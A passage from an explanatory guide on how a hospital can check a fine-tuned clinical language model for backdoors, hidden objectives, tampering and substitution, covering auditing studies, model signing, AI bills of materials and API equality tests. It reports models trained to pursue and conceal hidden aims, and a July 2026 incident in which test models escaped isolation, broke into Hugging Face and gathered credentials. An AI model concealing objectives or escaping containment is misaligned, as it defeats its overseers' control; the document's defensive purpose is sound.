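A customer can also screen prompts while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that looks for spikes in the values a LoRA adapter computes and rejects the prompts that cause them. The paper reports tests on 75 adapters with five kinds of attack, including triggers whose parts must appear in a certain order. Before using such a filter, the hospital should measure how many ordinary notes it rejects. At 1,000 notes a day, even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrongly blocked notes.

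### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Some harmful behaviour has no trigger. For instance, a model might subtly favour one drug company in every answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an exercise testing whether auditors could find a hidden aim of this kind.

One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Between them, they used conversations with the model, tools for examining its internal workings and searches of its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four succeeded.

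Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without the data failed. Only one team lacked the data, so skill or luck may have played a part, but the result is a good reason for the hospital to ask for training records even if it has the weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues have since tested auditing on a larger scale. They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

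The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped less, and one designed to push the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations, a method closer to how a provider would normally fine-tune a chatbot.

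All 56 models had something to find, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate. An agent that must make ten guesses will also make ten about a clean model. The hospital should treat each guess as a lead and test it on new prompts.

### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital can run all the tests below after delivery if it held back a random set of notes and planted its marks before training. Whether the model comes from the agreed base model is a separate question.

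| Test | What a suspicious result means | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the marks in the delivered model | If only the mark in the long notes ranks poorly, the provider may have dropped those notes | If every mark ranks first, the provider used at least some notes of each kind |
| Rank the marks in the provider's other models | A first place is strong evidence that the provider reused the notes | Little, because the model may not have memorised the mark |
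| Compare losses on sent and kept-back notes in those models | A large gap is strong evidence of reuse, if the hospital split the notes at random | Any effect of reuse was too small to detect |
| Let the delivered model write freely, and search for private text | A match with another client's record is strong evidence of undeclared data | Little |
| Scan the base model and the delivered model | A candidate trigger to try on fresh notes | Fixed-output backdoors are less likely |
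| Give an auditor the model and samples of its training data | A possible behaviour to test on new prompts | The auditor didn't find one, though even good auditors often miss them |

The marks and loss comparisons need output probabilities. A hospital whose provider returns only text can still try extraction and a conversational audit.

Suppose that 1 in 100 models like the hospital's has a backdoor, and that half of those backdoors have fixed outputs. A scanner finds 88% of the fixed-output kind, roughly Microsoft's rate, but none of the others, and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. These are the results for 10,000 models:

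| | Models | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-output backdoor | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Other backdoor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| No backdoor | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 44 of the 539 flagged models, about 8%, have a backdoor, so the hospital shouldn't accuse its provider based on a flag alone. It should add the suspected trigger to perhaps 100 fresh notes and compare the model's summaries with and without the trigger.

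Among the models that pass, the chance of a fixed-output backdoor falls from 0.5% to about 0.06%. The chance of any other kind of backdoor stays at about 0.5%, because the scanner cannot detect it. A second scanner that looks for fixed-output backdoors would do little to lower that chance, so the hospital should spend its money on a different type of test.

If the hospital confirms a trigger, it should also try the trigger on the base model. If the base model responds too, the problem began before the hospital's job, and fine-tuning the same base model again won't fix it. If only the delivered model responds, the hospital should look for the cause in its notes and the provider's work. In either case, it should stop using the model rather than try to repair it, because the TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors but found no way to be certain that one was gone.

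## Confirming that the model in use is the one that was checked

Every check so far applies to one set of weights. If the hospital tests a model in March and its server loads a different file in June, the March results are worth very little. A hospital that holds the file can rule this out with a hash and a signature, but one that has only an API must rely on the model's answers, which give weaker evidence.

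### Signing the model file

A language model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, the settings and a tokenizer. A change to any of these can change the model's answers, so hashing only the weights would miss tampering with the other files. A Dark Reading report from May 2026, listed by the news aggregator Toolradar, describes how an attacker can hijack a model's outputs and steal data by editing only the tokenizer file.

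OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole folder. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe several ways to use it. The most common relies on Sigstore, a free signing service, and works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
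2. The program creates a new pair of keys. The signer logs in to an existing account, such as a work email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account for a few minutes.
3. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts only additions.
5. The program saves the signature, the certificate and a proof of the log entry in a separate file, which travels with the model.

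Because the key lasts only minutes, nobody has to guard it for years. An attacker who takes over the signer's account could still sign a false model, but the signature would appear in the log, where the real owner could notice it.

To verify the model, the hospital's software checks the signature and the log entry, then hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying also has to name the expected signer and the service that confirms the signer's identity. A stranger could sign a tampered model and the signature would still be valid, so the hospital needs to get the provider's exact signing identity from the contract, not the download page.

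The public log may reveal details a hospital wants to keep private, such as an employee's email address and the date of a new model. The format also works with ordinary long-lived keys and private copies of Sigstore.

The provider should sign the model at delivery, and the hospital should add its own signature after testing. Each time the hospital's server loads a model, it can then refuse any that lacks the second signature. The server also needs a list of current versions, because a signature on an old model stays valid after the hospital finds a fault in it.

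Adoption is still patchy. OpenSSF reports that it has built model signing into NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, though it describes the Kaggle work as a prototype. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025. A hospital that downloads a base model will often find no signature, but it can record the model's hash and sign that itself.

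### Signed statements about training

A signature on a folder identifies who signed the files but not how anyone made them. For that, software engineers use in-toto, a format for signed statements about the steps that produced a file. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe its three parts: the subject (the file, identified by its hash), the type of claim, and the claim itself. A statement for the hospital's model might look like this:

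```
subject:     model.safetensors, hash W
claim type:  training record
claim:       base weights    hash A
             dataset         Merkle root B
             training code   hash C
             settings        1,000 steps of 128 notes, seed r
signed by:   provider's training service
```

The hash in the subject ties the claim to one exact file, so the provider can't attach a good record to a different model.

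SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) uses this format for records of how someone built a program, and grades how hard those records are to fake. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the users whose builds it runs. If a provider's engineers can use the key, they could sign any training record they liked, so the hospital should ask who has access to it.

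As with signed dataset records, even claims at the highest level may be false or, as Kainan and Hershman point out, leave out relevant facts.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using these statements at a checkpoint that every model must pass before deployment. The checkpoint would verify the signatures, scan the files and then allow, quarantine or block the model. They have not yet published test results, but a hospital could already follow the basic rule by keeping any model that arrives without the agreed evidence off the clinical network until somebody has investigated.

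### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, so that users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists the models, datasets and training settings. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Both were designed for ordinary software and later extended with fields for AI. Either would suit the hospital, provided its tools can read the one the provider uses.

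The hospital's most useful addition to an AIBOM is a column for how it knows each entry is correct. The example below assumes an open-weight base model and an auditor who repeated the whole training run and got exactly the same weights.

| Field | Entry | Declared or verified |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Clinical summariser 1.0, hash W | Verified: the hospital computed the hash |
| Base model | 8 billion weights, hash A | Verified: the auditor started from this file |
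| Base model's training data | "Public web pages and licensed text" | Declared by its developer |
| Fine-tuning data | 128,000 notes, Merkle root B | Verified: root recomputed and run repeated |
| Settings | 1,000 steps of 128 notes, seed r | Verified: run repeated |
| Software | Training libraries and versions, container hash | Verified: the auditor used the same container |
| Base model's licence | Commercial use allowed | Licence text verified; the developer's right to grant it declared |
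| Test score | 90% of held-back notes summarised correctly | Verified: the hospital ran the test |
| Known software flaws | None on 1 December | Verified on that date only |
| Hosting format | 16-bit weights | Declared by the host |

If the hospital had bought the same model through a closed fine-tuning API, most of the "verified" entries would be "declared" instead, but the AIBOM file would look the same.

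The hosting format is easy to leave out of a model's record. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes AIBOM fields for secure research environments, including the number format, the batch size and the type of processor used to run the model, all of which can affect its answers. Radanliev and colleagues also warn that software bill of materials (SBOM) generators often list different components for the same software. The hospital should therefore use the same generator when comparing two versions of a model, or it may mistake a difference between tools for a change in the model.

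### Government guidance

The G7's cybersecurity agencies published the first joint guidance on the contents of an AIBOM on 12 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) intends its minimum elements to supplement the ordinary SBOM, since an AI system is also a software system. The document groups the elements into seven clusters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. France's ANSSI expects revisions as the technology changes (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

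The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an ordinary SBOM in their technical documentation, as Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, notes. Agencies from more than a dozen countries updated their advice on ordinary SBOMs in July, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

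The guidance is voluntary, but the hospital's contract can require the provider to supply an AIBOM with the G7 elements. A provider that sells to governments may already be preparing one.

### AIBoMGen and TAIBOM

Most AIBOMs contain whatever the developer typed in. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that writes the AIBOM itself. A customer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings but can't run its own code. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs both a CycloneDX AIBOM and an in-toto record. In tests on a laptop-class machine, producing the AIBOM took under 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

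The ban on custom code makes the record credible, since a customer's code might falsify it. The ban also makes the platform very restrictive. The prototype handles only classification and regression in TensorFlow, so it couldn't train the hospital's language model. It also accepts poisoned data as long as the files are valid.

AIBoMGen protects against a dishonest user of the platform, but the hospital is worried about a dishonest provider. If the provider ran the platform, it would be vouching for its own work. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service, which would solve this problem if an agency did so.

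*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, gives each dataset, piece of code, set of weights and running system its own signed record, which links to the records it depends on. If the hospital learned a year later that one of its public datasets contained planted articles, it could follow the links to every model trained on that dataset and every server running those models. With separate lists, somebody would have to search each list.

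A signed hash, like any hash, can't reveal poison that was there from the start, so Safronov and colleagues overstate what TAIBOM can do when they list poisoning among the problems it detects. In their comparison, they are also too harsh on CycloneDX when they say it lacks cryptographic links between components and their records. AIBoMGen puts hashes and signatures in CycloneDX files, so the format allows them even if few people use them.

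The TAIBOM paper also acknowledges that there is no procedure yet for withdrawing a signature when a component turns out to be compromised. For very large datasets, it suggests signing only a sample, which, like other spot checks, would probably miss a small change.

### What has gone wrong at model hubs

Some model file formats, such as Python's widely known pickle format, store both the model's numbers and instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker who uploads such a file can therefore run programs on the machine of anyone who opens it. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only the numbers. Tan and colleagues recommend refusing the unsafe formats outright. Checking signatures does not replace this precaution, because a malicious file can have a valid signature.

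Fetching a model by name alone is also risky. If a developer closes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, software that fetches the model by name will download whatever the new owner puts there. Expired web domains create the same weakness in datasets. Attackers can also use a lookalike name. In May 2026, according to a Decrypt report that Toolradar lists, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter model was downloaded 244,000 times in under 18 hours and stole users' passwords before Hugging Face removed it. The hospital should fetch models by hash or exact version number, not by name alone.

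A break-in at the hub itself could affect everyone who downloads from it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

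Hugging Face followed this with a 23-page report later that month (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The company found no unauthorised change, software package or container image that had reached users. But the intruders may still have had the access to alter a package, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

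A customer that recorded its base model's hash in June could check in minutes whether the file had changed since then, by downloading it again and comparing the hashes. If the customer first computed the hash in August, it could only show that the file had not changed since August.

### Comparing an API's answers with reference answers

Suppose the hospital has its model's weights but pays another company to host them. The host could load a different file, and the hospital would see only the answers. A host that runs the model in a TEE can attest which weights it loaded. Without that attestation, the hospital can run the same prompts on its own copy and compare the answers with the host's.

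Checking whether the answers are identical won't work, because language models normally pick each token partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts to both copies, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then calculates

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups.

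Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. On average, two answers from the hospital's copy match at 12 positions, two from the API match at 13, and an answer from the copy matches one from the API at 9. The distance is 12 + 13 − (2 × 9) = 7. If the API were serving the same model as the hospital's copy, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To judge whether a distance of 7 is too large to be chance, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups and recalculates the distance between them, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 7 or more, the test flags the API.

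Gao and colleagues tried this on models whose weights they had altered, mostly by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory) or watermarking. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the alterations while wrongly flagging an unaltered model 5% of the time. It could usually detect even light fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

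In summer 2024, a study tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model) serving four Llama models. Eleven of them, or 35%, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these. Each audit cost less than $1. The figures are more than two years old, and hosts have since changed their software many times, so the 35% rate may no longer hold, but it is still a reason to test.

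The hospital could run the test every month, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

The customer should repeat the test with new answers whenever it gets an alarm, because the chance of two false alarms in a row is only 0.25%. However, if each test catches a real alteration 77.4% of the time, both tests will catch it only about 60% of the time.

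A customer of a closed model has no reference copy, but can save a set of answers on the day it finishes its own tests and compare later answers with those. This detects changes but doesn't reveal which model the host was running when the first answers were saved.

### Where this test fails

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results. On smaller models that the host had quantised, the test detected fewer than 20% of the changes, and usually about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model when a reputable host used different software.

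A host can make the test's job harder by replacing the model for only some requests. If it sends a fifth of them to a cheaper model, the average answer moves only a fifth as far from the reference. The test measures a squared distance, so the signal falls to

0.2² = 0.04,

or 4% of what it would be if the host replaced the model entirely. The hospital would need far more answers to see it.

The two papers' detection rates differ so much that the hospital shouldn't rely on either. It can measure the rate itself by quantising its copy of the model, running the test on that copy with its own prompts, and counting how often the test detects the change. If the test misses a change the hospital made itself, a clean result from the host is weak evidence that the host is running the model that was checked.

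### Using token probabilities and activations

Newer tests get more information from each answer by using the probabilities inside the hospital's reference copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test, the rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and about 100 from the reference copy, then scores every answer by how highly the reference copy ranks its tokens. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. Over 100 prompts, about 10 of the API's answers should therefore fall in the lowest-ranked tenth. An honest host would have 20 or more there only about 0.2% of the time. Because each prompt goes to the API only once, the host would find it difficult to recognise the test and switch to the right model for it.

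*DiFR* goes further by having both sides use the same random numbers. Suppose the model gives the next token a 60% chance of being "stable" and a 40% chance of being "improving", and the software chooses "stable" whenever its random number is below 0.60. If the hospital knows the random number, it knows which word to expect. Rounding differences on another machine might move the boundary to 0.599 and change one token in a thousand. A heavily quantised model might move it to 0.55 and change one in twenty. In a 300-token answer, that would be about 15 mismatches instead of 0.3. *DiFR* itself uses a more sensitive score than a count of mismatches, and it detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

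A second version uses activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while producing each token. The host compresses these into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer. The hospital runs the same text through its own copy, compresses the activations in the same way and checks whether the two fingerprints are close enough. This version reached the same AUC with only two tokens.

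Both versions need the host's cooperation, since it has to share its random numbers or its fingerprints. If the hospital checks only fingerprints, the host could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the correct one to get valid fingerprints. This takes less computation than writing the answer with the correct model. Some of the words would then be slightly unlikely choices for the correct model, so the hospital should check the tokens as well.

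These tests are statistical, as Xia and colleagues point out, and only a cryptographic proof can tie an individual answer to committed weights. They report that zkLLM takes just over 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. If the time shrinks in proportion to the model and the text, each proof for the hospital's model would take about four minutes per 1,000-token note. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 13 cents a note, or about $134 a day for 1,000 notes.

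The host could instead prove its answers for ten notes a day, which the hospital picks at random after receiving the answers. This would cost about $1.30 a day. If the host used a cheaper model for 5% of notes, the hospital would have a 40% chance of catching it each day and would almost certainly catch it within a month. Xia and colleagues also list one company's claim that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. That speed would make it practical to prove every answer, but the claim comes from a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

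### Finding the cause of a difference

A failed test doesn't show that the host cheated. Gao and colleagues found that some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have. A fault in the host's software can evidently distort answers more than replacing the model does.

The hospital can narrow down the cause by altering its own copy in various ways and finding which version the API's answers resemble most.

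| Possible cause | What the hospital can try | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Run its copy with 8-bit and 4-bit weights | The API matches one of these and not the original |
| Software bug | Use a wrong prompt format, a different randomness setting or another inference program | Answers go wrong in a consistent way, such as stopping early |
| Unannounced update | Compare with answers saved in earlier months | A sudden change on one date, often for all of the host's customers |
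| Substitution | Run smaller or cheaper models from the same family | The API matches one of them, perhaps only for some requests or at busy times |

These results won't show the host's intentions. Quantisation may be a sensible saving that the host forgot to mention, or a deliberate way to charge full price for a cheaper service. Either way, the contract requires the host to give notice of changes to the weights or number format. The hospital should send its prompts and results to the host and ask for an explanation, while doctors go back to the last version that passed.

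In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the test caught every swap between models from different families, even when it could compare only characters, not tokens. It caught about 75% of swaps between two related Llama models, the kind of swap a host would probably make to save money.

### Identifying an undeclared base model

A provider might also start from a different base model than the one it named, for example because the agreed one has an expensive licence. If the hospital has the delivered weights, it can compare them with published models. For two weight tables of the same shape, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

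similarity = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers at the same position in each table. Identical tables score 1. Two models trained from separate random starts should score close to 0. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million entries, chance alone would typically produce a score of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights so little that the score stays near 1, so even a score of 0.5 would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

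The hospital's case may be even simpler. If the provider trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the base model, any table the adapter didn't cover should match the agreed base model exactly.

A provider that wanted to hide the base model could reorder the internal units of each layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model would give the same answers, but a direct comparison of its weights with the base model's would fail. The tester would first have to work out which units correspond. A shared design, such as the same number of layers, is much weaker evidence than similar weights, because developers often copy published designs.

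Without the weights, the hospital can only compare the models' answers. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that models from the same family gave more similar answers than models of the same size. Comparing answers can therefore suggest which family a product's model belongs to. But a model trained on another model's answers may respond in a similar style, so a close match doesn't prove that the two share any weights.

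A careless label can reveal a model's base sooner than a statistical test can. In March 2026, the coding-software company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user soon noticed a model name in the software's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi, but said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into its own training. A co-founder said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised.

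The arrangement appears to have been lawful, but it mattered to customers because anyone investigating Composer 2's training data in the model's first hours would have read Cursor's documents and had no reason to look at Moonshot's. With a data warranty like the hospital's, which identifies the base weights by hash, they would have known where to look.
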